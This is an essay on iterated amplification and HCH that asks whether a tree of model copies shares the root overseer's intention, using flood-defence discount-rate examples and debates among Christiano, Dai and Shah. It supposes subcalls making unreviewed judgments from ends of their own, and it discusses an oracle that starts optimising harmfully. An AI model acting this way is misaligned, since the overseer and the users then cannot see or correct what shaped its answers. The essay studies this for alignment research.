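# Whether an amplified question-answering tree's intention is the root overseer's intention

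## What an amplified tree is, and what it means to ask whose intention it has

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too large for any one person to perform or judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Nobody can tell that a proposed policy is right just by looking at it, and its results take years to appear. But a person may still know how to break such a task into smaller ones, give those to assistants, and combine their answers. In amplification the assistants are copies of an AI model. If the person and several copies together do better than one copy alone, the model can learn from the group's answers, and the next round starts with better assistants.

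According to Christiano and colleagues, the group's objective is implicit in how the person coordinates the copies; nobody writes it down. In a large arrangement, nearly all the thinking happens below that person, in reply to questions the person may never have seen. So even if the person means well and the copies only help, the whole arrangement may not be trying to do what the person is trying to do. Whether it is depends partly on how the scheme works and partly on what one means by an intention.

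### From a question to an answer

The process starts when a question reaches the *root*, the human or model at the top that will also write the final answer. The root thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help and puts it to a copy. It reads the reply, asks another question, and after some number of rounds answers the original. Christiano and colleagues fix the number of rounds, k, in advance, so that a full record of the root's work looks like this:

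(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

Q is the question the root received, each Qᵢ is a smaller question with reply Aᵢ, and A is the final answer. Each consultation of a copy is a *subcall*. If a copy's question is too hard for it, it can consult further copies, as the root did. The root and all the subcalls that contribute to its answer, at any depth, form an *amplified tree*.

Ought, a research non-profit that ran experiments on such schemes, illustrates the mechanics with a multiplication in its review *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The root wants to know 351 × 5019. It can ask one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, then add the replies. The copies can split their own problems again until each is trivial. Ought imagines human workers with fifteen minutes each, so a hard problem gets solved only if many people each do a small piece of it. OpenAI's *Learning complex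 goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives a less tidy example, defending a collection of servers and routers. The person splits this task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. At the bottom of the tree, someone judges whether one line of a log file is suspicious.

These cases differ in how much they leave the copy to decide. There is one right answer to 300 × 5019, and a copy that gives any other is mistaken. The same holds for the only experiments in the 2018 paper, which used five toy algorithmic tasks with a hard-coded program in place of the person. In one task, the model had to apply a permutation (a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items) many times. The program split the question of where an item ends up after 2k reshufflings into two steps, first finding where the item is after k and then finding where that result goes after k more.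 The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. This is decent evidence that the training loop can work, but not evidence about intention, because every question had one right answer and left the copies nothing to decide.

The paper's own example of a realistic task, which nobody ran, is deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. Christiano and colleagues note that combining the answers in this task requires value judgments, such as what kinds of risk to accept. A copy that receives such a question has *discretion*, the freedom to settle a matter that its question left open. If it uses that freedom in a way that affects the final answer, and the root neither made nor examined the choice, the result is an *unreviewed judgment*.

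### HCH and distillation

In any one round of training, the tree is shallow. The root consults copies of the current model, and each copy replies directly. But the current model learned from an earlier group of a root and its copies, and those copies learned from a still earlier group. The hope is that the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

Paul Christiano had already described the ideal form of that team in 2016 as HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a perfect imitation of himself, which can consult another, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as the best precise specification he had of a person's "enlightened judgment". *Epistemology of HCH* describes HCH's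 main use as an ideal that defines what a question-answerer aligned with a particular human should be like, and that practical schemes try to approximate.

The definition determines a single answer only if the questions get easier as they are passed down the tree. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, each Hugh repeats what the Hugh below him says, and any answer would satisfy the definition. Hugh can avoid this by answering easy questions himself and splitting the hard ones. In the finite versions that Ought discusses, a budget also prevents it, since each caller decides how many further calls a subcall may use.

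In *strong HCH*, a later extension, a caller can send a follow-up question to a copy it has already consulted, with the earlier exchange intact. Messages can also contain pointers to other copies, so a copy can consult one it did not call up itself.

*Distillation* is the step in which a model learns to give the tree's answers directly, without the tree. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and describes combining the two steps by repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). Christiano and colleagues say that the trained model may solve a task in a totally different way from the human's decomposition, which is no longer used after training. So even a perfect account of the tree's intention would leave open what the distilled model is trying to do.

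### Root, user and training designer

In HCH, the person who asks the question is also the person at the top of the tree. This makes it easy to overlook that an asker and a root overseer can want different things.

When a town council asks for advice on flood defence, the council is the *user*, and the answer should serve its wishes. The *root* is whoever or whatever splits the question and writes the advice, such as a planning engineer or a model that imitates one. The *training designer* is the person or company that decided earlier which engineer to imitate, which questions to train on and how many subcalls to allow. The 2018 paper separates the last two roles. A human expert splits questions and combines answers, and a system designer is responsible for choosing the distribution of training questions.

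Informal discussion of alignment can blur whose intention is meant. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano first explains alignment as an AI trying to do what "you" want, then a few sentences later as trying to do what "we" want, and then describes the bad case as a system at cross purposes with humanity. This is fine in conversation, but the distinction matters because the council, the engineer, the company and humanity do not all want the same flood defences.

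The difference matters for what a proof about the root would establish. Suppose the engineer prefers large concrete structures, while the council wants the cheapest protection it can get. A tree that carried out the engineer's intention perfectly would fail the council. Someone who wants to trust the advice needs the tree to be trying to do what the root is trying to do, and the root to be trying to do what the user wants. Arguments about amplification often assume the second condition by placing a well-meaning human at the root, but the structure of the tree puts the first in doubt.

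### Trying to do what someone wants

The standard of success in most of this literature is *intent alignment*. In 2018, Christiano defined an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns motive, not knowledge or ability, so an assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be fully aligned.

In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. Whether the assistant is trying to do what the user wants depends on how we read "what the user wants". On the *de dicto* reading, the assistant's aim is "whatever the user wants", under that very description, so it is trying to do what the user wants but is mistaken about the fruit. On the *de re* reading, the phrase refers to the particular thing the user wants, which is oranges, and the assistant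 was not trying to get them. Christiano means the definition *de dicto*, so errors about the user's wishes, including moral and psychological errors, count against the assistant's competence but not its alignment.

This reading usefully separates two kinds of failure that call for different repairs. A system with the right aim and wrong beliefs has some reason to accept correction, whereas a system with some other aim may not. The drawback is that whether an assistant is aligned now depends on why it bought the apples, which we can't tell from the purchase alone. We can ask a single human assistant, but Christiano conceded that it was unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system, and people were already disputing in 2018 whether they apply to a system of many agents.

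### Ends, means and the readiness to revise

Part of the difficulty is that "intention" covers several things. Someone who intends to be in Leeds by noon for a meeting has an end, being there, and has settled on a means, perhaps the 9:15 train. She is also ready to revise her plan. If she hears that the 9:15 is not running, she will look for another train, and if the meeting moves to York, she will give up on Leeds. We would hesitate to say she had the intention if she had the end and the ticket but would keep waiting on the platform whatever was announced.

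A single traveller has the end, chooses the means and is ready to revise the plan, but in a tree these can be separated. The root can have the end of advising the council well while a copy far below picks some of the means. The root may also be entirely willing to drop a bad assumption but never hear of it.

The *delegation view* holds that the root is the only real agent in the tree, so that the tree's intention is the root's. Its rival, the *system view*, holds that the whole tree can be trying to do something which the root alone need not settle. Given the distinction between ends and means, one can hold the delegation view in two strengths:

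- **The strong claim:** the tree has no aim, and chooses no means, that is not the root's.
- **The weak claim:** the overall end is the root's, but subcalls may choose means that are their own.

The strong claim implies the weak one and is much easier to refute, since a single choice of means that belongs to a subcall and not to the root is enough. The weak claim holds however many such choices there are, as long as the subcalls make them to serve the root's end. It fails if a subcall introduces its own end and that end shapes the answer.

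How much the strong claim covers depends on how we read "is the root's". A means might be the root's because the root chose it, or because the root looked at it and let it stand. A more generous defender would also count any means the root *would* have accepted on reflection. The claim then covers far more of what happens in a tree, but it describes what the root would do if it knew more, and an intention is ordinarily something a person already has.

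The weak claim has its own difficulty, which comes from the instructions that copies receive. Ought describes the intended behaviour of each copy as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Each copy therefore serves its immediate caller, which is the root only for copies on the first level. Below that, the root's goal reaches a copy only through a series of questions, each written to get help with a smaller problem. The goal may well arrive intact, but the weak claim is about whether it does, and good intentions at the root don't settle that.

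### The flood-defence case

Suppose each call in the town's tree makes four subcalls, down to a depth of four. There are 4 copies on the first level, 16 on the second, 64 on the third and 256 on the fourth, for a total of 340 subcalls. The root reads the four answers returned by its own subcalls.

The council can afford one project. The root asks how badly the town is likely to flood, which defences are feasible, which of those has the greatest net value, and what residents are likely to object to. The answer to the second question leaves a sea wall and a warning system. A first-level copy gets the third question, about net value, and asks a second-level copy what thirty years of benefits from each project are worth today. The second-level copy needs a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of waiting. It asks a third-level copy which rate to use.

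The transit example of Christiano and colleagues has almost the same structure. Their sketch splits the comparison of the two designs into several questions, one of them about total cost. That question includes how to trade off immediate costs against distant ones, which in turn includes the instruction to "evaluate our intrinsic time preferences", three steps below the root. The sketch does not specify whose preferences "our" refers to. The items listed beside this instruction are factual, such as the interest rate on the project's debt and the return on other uses of the money.

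The town's third-level copy could defend more than one reply. If it goes by what the town pays to borrow, it might say 5%. If it thinks that people who will live in the town in thirty years should count for nearly as much as people who live there now, it might say 2%. (The figures are only illustrative.) The value today of a benefit b, which comes at the end of each year for n years at discount rate r, is

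b × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

The sea wall costs 100 and yields 6 a year for 30 years. The warning system costs 10 and yields 1.5 a year over the same period. The net value is the value today of the benefits, minus the cost:

| Discount rate | Wall: benefits today | Wall: net value | Warning system: benefits today | Warning system: net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 134.4 | 34.4 | 33.6 | 23.6 |
| about 2.8% | 120.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
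| 5% | 92.2 | −7.8 | 23.1 | 13.1 |

At a rate of 5%, the wall is worth less than it costs and the tree recommends the warning system, but at 2% it recommends the wall. The recommendation changes at about 2.8%, well within the range a sensible person might pick.

The third-level copy replies "5%", since a single figure is the most helpful answer for a caller in the middle of a calculation. The second-level copy reports that the benefits are worth 92.2 and 23.1, without mentioning the rate. The first-level copy subtracts the costs and reports that the warning system has the greater net value. The root reads that sentence and advises the council accordingly. No copy has miscalculated or hidden anything, but the choice of rate decided the outcome, and it was a judgment that nobody reviewed.

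The root did choose some of the means in this case. It asked for the project with the greater *net value*, when it could have asked for the greater benefit per unit of cost. By that second measure the warning system wins at either discount rate, by 3.4 to 1.3 at 2% and by 2.3 to 0.9 at 5%. So the discount rate could reverse the advice only because of the measure the root chose. A defender of the strong claim can fairly point out that the root framed the problem and the copy only filled in a detail the root had left open. But the root did not supply the rate, and may not have known that one was needed. The defender therefore has to explain how "5%" was nonetheless the root's choice.

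The weak claim requires less, but its requirement is harder to observe, because the root reads the same recommendation whichever of two reasons led the third-level copy to choose 5%. The copy may have chosen it as its best guess at what the town would want. Then it was like an assistant buying apples for someone who may prefer oranges, and on the de dicto reading it was still trying to serve the user. Or it may have chosen 5% because it thinks people thirty years from now matter less, whatever the town may want. Then the choice of how the town will protect itself rests on a goal that belongs to neither the root nor the council.

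## The case that the tree's intention is the root's

A defender of the delegation view can reply that the example puts too much weight on one number. The root decided to compare the projects, chose net value as the measure, read the answers and wrote the advice. If a planner had done the whole calculation alone and typed in 5% without much thought, nobody would deny that the advice reflected her intention. On this view, it should not matter that a copy typed the number instead.

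Four arguments support this reply, based on the root's control over the work, the fact that subcalls exist only to serve the root, the way people fill in their own plans, and how we ordinarily say who did what. Most of them support the weak claim (the overall end is the root's) much better than the strong one (every choice of means is the root's too).

### What the root controls

In the procedure that Christiano and colleagues describe, the root picks each subquestion and, after seeing the replies, decides how to answer. A copy of the model does nothing until someone asks it a question, and its reply reaches the user only if the root uses it. At the start of training, the model replies at random, so the human at the root ignores the replies and answers whatever they can unaided. If the root can drop the copies like this without changing what it is trying to do, they look a lot like tools.

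The root also supplies the standard of success. A program that learns a board game can check its moves against the result of the game, but a question about flood defence has no score, and the objective is only implicit in how the root coordinates the copies. So if the tree is trying to give good advice, the root is the natural place to look for what "good" means. This is the most persuasive part of the argument from control, because it concerns the goal of the work as well as who gives the orders.

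But the root can only reject a reply based on what it can see in that reply. In the flood case, the root could have rejected the recommendation of the warning system, but it had no reason to, since the sentence it read did not mention a discount rate. Being free to ignore that sentence did not let the root choose the rate.

The root's control may also weaken as the copies improve. Christiano and colleagues mention in passing that once the model is very sophisticated, the root might delegate even identifying a useful subquestion. The root would then ask one copy what to ask and put the resulting questions to others. It could still refuse, but otherwise it would be approving a copy's plan. In the flood case, the choice of net value might then have come from a copy as well.

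To save human effort, the 2018 design trains a second model, a "human predictor", on records of the human's decisions. This predictor then takes the human's place and works with the copies to generate the training data. In the toy experiments, where a program played the human, the predictor needed only tens of thousands of examples, whereas learning the tasks directly took tens of millions. The saving makes sense, since splitting a problem is much easier than solving it. But this design complicates the argument from control, because a small share of the work has to convey the root's whole intention, and the root may itself be an imitation of the person whose intention we had in mind.

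### Work that exists only because someone asked

A subcall starts when a caller asks it a question and ends when it returns an answer. Unlike an employee, who has rent to pay, a career to think about and an opinion of the boss, it has no life outside the question that could pull against the job. Its work has a point because the caller needs an answer, the caller's work has a point because of the question above it, and so on up to the root. On this argument, every purpose in the tree derives from the one at the top, much as the purpose of a sum in the margin of a letter derives from the letter.

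This explains well why the work happens, but it explains less about what the worker brings to it. Suppose an office hires a temp for one afternoon to sort job applications. She is there only because the office called, but if she dislikes applicants from a certain school, the shortlist will still reflect that. Likewise, a copy that answers as a particular human would answer brings that human's tastes to the work. In strong HCH, where callers can return with follow-up questions, the copy may also persist after its first answer.

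The argument also proves too much. If a derived purpose were enough to make a subcall the root's tool, it would also make the root the council's tool, because the root starts work only when the council asks it something and stops when the advice is written. The tree's intention would then be the council's, no matter who was at the top. But an engineer at the top who privately prefers concrete could plainly fail the council by trying to do something other than what it wants. So working in response to someone else's question does not show that an agent has no aims of its own, and this applies to the copies as much as to the engineer.

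### Plans with gaps in them

People usually intend to do something before they have settled every detail. The philosopher Michael Bratman builds his account of intention on this fact in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), which draws on his earlier book-length theory (Bratman 1987). In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not decided how to get from his hotel to the airport. His plan is *partial*, and he has to fill the gap. He rules out an afternoon limousine because he plans to meet an old friend then. A cab or a bus after the meeting would work, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost.

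So even an incomplete plan makes certain questions relevant (how to reach the airport) and filters the answers (nothing that clashes with the friend). Bratman (2017) likewise says in *Rational Planning Agency* that prior partial plans settle practical questions about the future, and thereby pose problems of means, filter the solutions and guide action. The traveller already intends to fly home before he has picked the bus.

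A defender of the delegation view can use this. The root intends to advise the council well, but its plan doesn't specify a discount rate, so a copy supplies one. The root can still intend the advice without having thought about discount rates. If intending something required thinking of every such detail, hardly anyone would intend anything.

Bratman's theory, however, is about one person filling in their own plan. The defender has extended it to a plan that others fill in, and the filter does not work well there. Bratman rules out the limousine because the person looking for transport is the same person who knows about the friend. Suppose he had asked a hotel porter to arrange a ride to the airport for a Sunday evening flight. The porter might well book the limousine, which would get him to the airport but clashes with a plan the porter never heard about. In a tree, each new question may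 leave out a fact like the one about the friend. If the council's letter says that the town should treat its next generation fairly, the root may know at once that 5% is too high, but the third-level copy, which received a question about a calculation, has never seen the letter.

The demand to fill gaps has a similar problem. Bratman says a plan becomes incoherent unless the planner fills it in at least as far as she *believes* is now required. The traveller knows he has no way of getting to the airport, so he must find one. A root that does not know that comparing the projects requires a discount rate sees no gap to fill. It can be a coherent planner even though a copy three levels down chooses the rate.

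The stability of intentions, the main subject of Bratman's 1992 paper, also bears on the generous version of the strong claim, which counts a means as the root's if the root would have accepted it on reflection. Bratman argues that it is often reasonable to carry out an intention without reconsidering it, even if one would reasonably have dropped it after reconsidering, because reconsidering takes time and upsets other plans. In one of his cases, someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. Suppose she goes in without reconsidering. She intends to see the play, even if she would have chosen the concert after ten minutes' thought. If she can intend something that she would have rejected on reflection, it is hard to see how the fact that she would have accepted a plan on reflection could be enough to make her intend it. The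 fact that the root would have agreed to 5% may be a good reason to trust the advice, but it doesn't mean the root intended 5%.

### The house and the forged letters

We say that a woman built a house by the river even if she never laid a brick. We also say that a forger committed a fraud when he wrote the letters and had an innocent clerk post them. The clerk intended to post some letters, and nobody goes looking for a second fraudulent intention in him. These are ordinary, settled ways of talking, and they show that an intention can reach its object through other people who do not share it or even know of it. The delegation view extends them to trees. (Proxies who vote for an absent shareholder, and companies that seem to have minds of their own, are harder cases of the same kind.)

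The house example supports the weak claim. The owner wanted the house, paid for it and decided what sort of house it would be, and the builders' many small choices don't make it any less hers. But suppose the builders ran the water pipes along the north wall, where they freeze every January. Unless someone had shown her the drawings, we would not say that she intended, or even chose, to put the pipes there. We would attribute that decision to the builders. The example already distinguishes ends from means, and this distinction counts against the strong claim.

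The forger example supports the strong claim better, because the clerk had nothing important to decide. The forger had written and addressed the letters, and it didn't matter which letterbox the clerk used. The clerk is like the copy that multiplies 300 by 5019, but a copy that has to choose between 2% and 5% does have something important to decide.

The forgery case also differs from the flood tree in who is ignorant, which counts against the defender. We assign the fraud to the forger partly because he knows what makes posting those letters a fraud, and the clerk does not. In the flood tree, the root doesn't know about the choice on which its advice depends. The third-level copy at least knew that it was choosing a rate, though not that a sea wall depended on it. If intention goes with understanding what is being done, the root has no special claim to have intended the 5% rate, and perhaps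 nobody in the tree intended a recommendation that rested on it.

### Amplification as work that a human directs

Writers on amplification often describe the tree in the delegation view's terms without arguing for that view. Ajeya Cotra does this in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, her 2018 summary of Christiano's proposal, where she compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests moves and a search procedure that finds better ones by consulting the network many times while looking ahead. The network then learns to predict what the search will choose, and the cycle repeats. The search is a fixed algorithm, whereas Cotra writes that amplification in Christiano's scheme is "interactive and human-directed", so human decisions take the place of the search.

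The comparison fits the delegation view. Nobody thinks that each call to the Go network has its own plans for the game. The network is a subroutine, and if anything in the program is trying to win, it is the larger process that uses the network. If a human replaces the search, it is natural to think that only the human is trying to achieve anything.

Cotra's main example is a human, H, who works as a personal assistant. H asks one copy of the model to find a time for the client's regular team meetings, another to decide what to order the client for lunch, and another to balance the client's budget. H uses these copies "along with other tools" such as external memory. Cotra also compares H to a chief executive, who can get orders of magnitude more done in a day by delegating to a large team. Unlike external memory, the members of that team have opinions of their own, and much of the difficulty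 of running a company comes from that.

Cotra's explanation of why alignment might survive amplification relies on good conduct by every copy. She says each copy, in each of its individual decisions, continues to act just as a human personal assistant would act, and so "we can hope" that the larger system preserves alignment. If H were the only agent, one would expect a reason about H, such as that H means well and is in charge. But even if H meant well, Cotra's argument would fail if a copy ordered a small salad because it thought the client was getting fat.

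One of Cotra's conditions for the scheme to work is that, given an aligned agent, it must be possible to call it many times as a subroutine in a way that reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimisation. This treats the subroutine as something that can be aligned or misaligned, which we don't do with a tool such as a notebook. A defender could answer that "aligned" just means reliable here, as when we ask whether a ruler is straight. That is a fair reading of some of what Cotra says, since she describes a good copy as one that behaves as the human would have behaved. But behaving as a human assistant would includes using judgment when the instructions don't cover a case, which a ruler never has to do.

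Wei Dai, a frequent critic of amplification, describes a similar dependence in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* He says Christiano's approach works only if people already have some notion of "corrigibility" (helping users without taking control away from them) and amplification preserves it. He suggests that the details of this notion may be implicit, like the knowledge a person uses to translate a sentence. If so, the root cannot simply write them into its questions, and the copies must already have them.

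Cotra's account also leaves it unclear who the overseer is after the first round. She writes that the larger system, H together with the copies, takes over H's role as overseer and trains the next model, but her pseudocode puts the same human H at the head of the group in every round. Her description fits the system view as well as it fits the delegation view. A supporter of the delegation view will say that there is no conflict because the group's oversight is H's oversight, carried out through the group, but this assumes the claim in dispute.

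### Every copy is a root

HCH is the hardest case for this view because the copies are the same kind of thing as the human at the top. Each copy can consult copies of its own, so each is the root of a smaller tree, and the argument from control applies to it unchanged.

Take the third-level copy that chose 5%, and call it C. The copy that asked it about the rate, on the second level, is B. Now suppose that in any tree the root is the only agent:

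1. C is the root of a tree made up of itself and the four copies below it, so C is an agent.
2. C also belongs to B's tree, in which B is the only agent, so C is not an agent.

C did one piece of thinking and can't have been both an agent and not an agent while doing it. The town's tree has 84 copies in C's position, since every copy on the first three levels can consult copies of its own.

The definition of HCH makes the problem worse. Suppose someone directly asks Hugh, the man every copy imitates, what discount rate a town should use, and he thinks it over and says 5%. If a copy three levels down gets the same question in the same words, the definition requires it to give the same answer by exactly imitating his thinking. On the delegation view, the first answer is Hugh's decision and the second is a tool's output, even though nothing in what Hugh thought or did distinguishes them.

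The natural reply is that rank makes the difference, even between agents of the same kind. A ship's captain and first mate may have the same training and certificate, and the mate could command the ship tomorrow, but today only the captain sets the destination and answers for the voyage. In the same way, the top-level Hugh is the agent of the tree because the tree is answering *his* question and his answer goes to the user. Wei Dai asked whether only the top-level optimiser's motives count in such systems, and this reply implies that they do.

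The reply is right that rank is real and doesn't require a difference in kind. It also removes the contradiction, provided "agent" means something like "the one in command of this tree". C can command a small tree and be under command in a larger one, as a ship's mate commands the night watch and obeys the captain.

But this is a different claim from the one the delegation view started with. The mate is still an agent when the captain is aboard. If he sees a light off the bow and turns to port, he decided to turn for his own reasons, and the captain may never hear about it. Command makes the voyage the captain's, but other people on the ship still make decisions and have intentions of their own. At least for HCH, where every copy is an exact imitation of a person, the claim that the root is the only real agent seems false.

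The tree's intention may still be the root's when the tree is built from simpler models. A model that can only multiply, or only flag odd lines in a log file, may not be capable of intending anything, in which case the only intention in the tree is the root's. So the objection from recursion is strongest in the idealised case. This is a problem for the view, because people use the idealised case to define what an aligned question-answerer should be like.

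The defender can still make the weak claim that the tree serves Hugh's end. If every copy is an exact imitation of Hugh, and Hugh wants to advise the council well, then a copy that fills a gap fills it with Hugh's values rather than someone else's. The sameness of the copies refutes "only agent", but it is also some of the best evidence for the weak claim.

Even so, it is evidence that the copies share Hugh's values, and people with the same values can still decide differently. A Hugh who has fifteen minutes to say which rate a calculation should use may look up the town's borrowing rate and reply 5%. A Hugh with the council's letter on his desk may think about the children in the low-lying streets and say 2%. The answers differ because he knows different things in the two positions, not because he has changed his mind, and the tree's advice depends on which position he was in when the question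 came.

### What the view still has to show

The strong claim needs an account of how a delegate's answer to an open question can be the root's own choice when the root never knew there was a choice. None of the four arguments gives one. The weak claim is in better shape, but for it to survive unreviewed judgments a defender has to show that:

- when a question leaves something open, the copy settles it by trying to serve its caller, and through the caller the root, and not by some end of its own;
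- the root's constraints reach the copies that need them, or the root sees enough of what comes back to notice when a copy has broken one;
- where the root can't look for itself, further copies can look on its behalf without adding unreviewed judgments that matter just as much;
- the root's end is still its own after it has read the replies, since a root that takes its aims from its subcalls would command the tree in name only.

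## The case that the root is not the only agent

The defender still has to show that copies with their own judgment will use that judgment on the root's behalf. Wei Dai raised an extreme version of this problem with Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in the discussion that followed Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment. Dai asked whose motives count when a root with only good intentions consults something far more capable than itself.

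### A well-meaning human and an oracle

Shah liked Christiano's definition because it splits building a useful AI into two jobs. The first is to get a system that tries to do what we want (motivation), and the second is to make it good enough to succeed (competence). He thought the first was the urgent one, because a system that is trying to help will still make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause, say, human extinction.

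Dai doubted that the problem of motivation can be separated from the problem of competence. Suppose we solve motivation by building a perfect imitation of a human who wants to help the user. The imitation is only as capable as the human, so we give it a superintelligent *oracle*, a machine that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the oracle starts optimising for something harmful while working out a reply. In most of the futures Dai imagines, this destroys the world. Is that a failure of motivation, of competence, or of both?

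Amplification also adds competence by giving a well-meaning human something to ask, so the example is in effect a tree with a single subcall. Shah first answered that the failure is pretty clearly one of competence. The imitation would presumably say that it doesn't want the world destroyed, and it presumably didn't foresee what its question would do. A supporter of the delegation view would likewise look at what the root wanted and treat everything after that as a mistake about consequences. Christiano's definition gives this some support, because it allows an aligned assistant to make errors such as building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

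Dai replied that it also looks like a failure of motivation, because once the oracle starts optimising harmfully, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what the user wants. The alternative is to count only the top-level optimiser's motives, so that if it meant well at the start, later failures of motivation further down don't matter. Dai pointed out that this would seem to leave *inner alignment* (the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the aim its designers trained it for) outside alignment.

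He then asked whether safety researchers would be helping to align the system if they worked out in advance which questions won't set the oracle off. If only the root's wishes matter, they would not, because those wishes were already fine. Dai found that answer really counterintuitive. Shah gave it anyway, saying that the imitation was aligned and the researchers had helped to make it more competent.

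This is right as a description of the human. A hospital manager who hires a poisoner on good references has been careless but did not mean to kill anyone. The patients' safety, however, depends more on the poisoner's motives than on the manager's. Shah put motivation first because a well-meaning system's mistakes are less dangerous, presumably in part because such a system would want to correct them. The manager would want to correct the mistake on finding out, but the poisoner, who has access to the drugs, would not. So we can classify the oracle's behaviour as a competence problem, but then we can no longer infer from the root's good intentions that the tree's mistakes will be less dangerous.

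Shah's second answer was very different from his first. He said he had been thinking about the human imitation, while Dai was asking about the whole system. The whole system contains several agents, and he wouldn't apply reasoning about single agents to it. If someone insisted, he would say that the system fails on motivation, mostly because it doesn't really have a single motivation. He still thought the human was aligned, but he did not attribute the human's motive to the whole system.

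This surprised Dai because amplification is supposed to converge to HCH, which is also a system of many agents. If the concept of motivation doesn't apply to such systems, it doesn't apply to amplification either, and "trying to do what the user wants" is the wrong standard for one of the main schemes people hoped would meet it. Dai correctly predicted that Christiano would disagree with Shah.

### What many agents can be trying to do

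Christiano replied that if it is useful at all to talk about what something is trying to do, we can talk that way about a group of agents as well as about one. He added that a single agent need not have a single aim. His example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable account of its environment and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. According to Christiano, even AIXI can put considerable optimisation into things other than reward, including in cases where it seems to "know" that its actions won't lead to reward. If he is right, the delegation view has a problem at the top of the tree, because identifying the tree's intention with the root's gives the tree a single intention only if the root has one.

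On Christiano's account, whether a group of agents is trying to do one thing depends on its coherence. He gave the example of many agents that have converged to a *Pareto-efficient* compromise, which means that none of them could get more of what it wants without another getting less. It makes sense to talk about the one thing such a group is trying to do. Similarly, a coalition government can be trying to carry out a programme that no minister would have written alone. Coherence gives the system view a definite condition for when it applies.

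Christiano held that the oracle is not aligned when it receives a question that causes it to optimise for something harmful, and that the human and the oracle together are not aligned in situations where the human would ask such a question. He made no allowance for the human's good intentions. Dai noticed that this makes alignment a property of a system in a situation, and asked when anyone could call an AI aligned without specifying the situation. One possible answer is when we can reasonably expect to keep it out of the situations where its alignment fails. By that standard, a root that asks careless questions makes its tree less aligned, even if it means well, whereas on the delegation view its carelessness could only make the tree less competent.

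Whether the flood-defence tree is aligned depends on why the third-level copy chose a discount rate of 5%. Christiano suggested, while admitting that it wasn't great, that a system with several aims is aligned if everything it is trying to do is what the user wants. By that standard, the tree is aligned if the copy was guessing at the council's wishes, even wrongly. If the copy was acting on its own preference for people alive today, then one of the tree's aims is not what the council wants, and the tree is misaligned despite the engineer's good intentions. But if the council asks the same tree which streets to evacuate tonight, no copy needs a discount rate, so the preference has no effect and the tree may be aligned in that situation.

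A supporter of the delegation view can argue that the tree's coherence comes from the root. Hundreds of copies work together because each is answering part of one question, and the root decided how to divide it. So when a tree meets the system view's condition of having a single aim, that aim is the root's, and the system view adds nothing.

This may well be true of a tree whose root has divided the question carefully. But coherence is a matter of whether a system's aims fit together, so it can't show who supplied them. Suppose a human engineer is at the top, every copy below her is the same model, and that model gives less weight to people thirty years from now. The tree will use a 5% discount rate in every branch. It will be coherent, but it will pursue an aim that the engineer never wanted and the council never requested. A tree of identical models may even achieve this kind of coherence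 more easily than the kind a root has to impose through its questions.

### Two discount rates in one tree

After reading Christiano's answers, Shah withdrew his general statement about systems of many agents. He wrote that he should have said that this particular system, the human with the oracle, did not have a single thing it was trying to do. One can then say that the system is not aligned without being able to say what it is trying to do instead, just as one can say that a crowd wandering in all directions is not heading for the station without naming another destination.

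Shah thought HCH might be one of the few systems of many agents that is coherent, though he wasn't sure that he believed it. Dai answered that HCH can be incoherent too, for instance if copies low in the tree work on subgoals that conflict. (His other example was a root that asks for the user's utility function and then for the action that maximises it.)

Even exact copies of one person can conflict in this way. The Hugh who has fifteen minutes and says 5%, and the Hugh who has read the council's letter and says 2%, can both turn up in the same tree. Suppose the council now wants a drainage plan. One branch considers clearing the culverts less often, which would save 30 now and cause 100 of extra flood damage in thirty years. Another considers a pump that costs 50 now and would prevent 100 of damage in thirty years. At a rate of 5%, damage of 100 in thirty years counts for 23.1 today, and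 at 2% it counts for 55.2. (These figures, like the earlier ones, are only illustrative.)

| Measure | Net value at 5% | Net value at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the culverts less often | 6.9 | −25.2 |
| Buy the pump | −26.9 | 5.2 |
| Do both | −20.0 | −20.0 |

The first branch happens to use a 5% discount rate and recommends less clearing, while the second uses 2% and recommends the pump. Each is right by its own rate, but neither mentions the rate to the root. The two recommendations seem compatible, so the root puts both in the plan. The town is now 20 poorer and will suffer the same damage in thirty years as if it had done nothing. Doing nothing would have been better by either rate, so the plan is not a Pareto-efficient compromise between them. There doesn't seem to be an answer to how much weight this tree is trying to give to people thirty years from now.

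If the branches had settled on an intermediate discount rate, such as 3.5%, damage of 100 in thirty years would have been valued at 35.6 today, and the tree would have recommended neither measure. The tree would have had a coherent attitude to the future that neither copy started with.

The original flood tree didn't have this problem because only one branch needed a discount rate. When a bigger question has more branches that need one, the copies have more chances to disagree without anybody noticing.

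The root's intention doesn't become the tree's just because the tree has no single intention of its own. Defenders of the delegation view could reply that this leaves only the root's intention, as they claimed, and anyone who had to name one intention behind the drainage plan would name the root's. But if a general intends to hold a bridge while his soldiers run away from it, we wouldn't say that the army is trying to hold the bridge. The general's intention is real and may be the only one worth recording, but people who live by the bridge can't rely on the army to carry it out.

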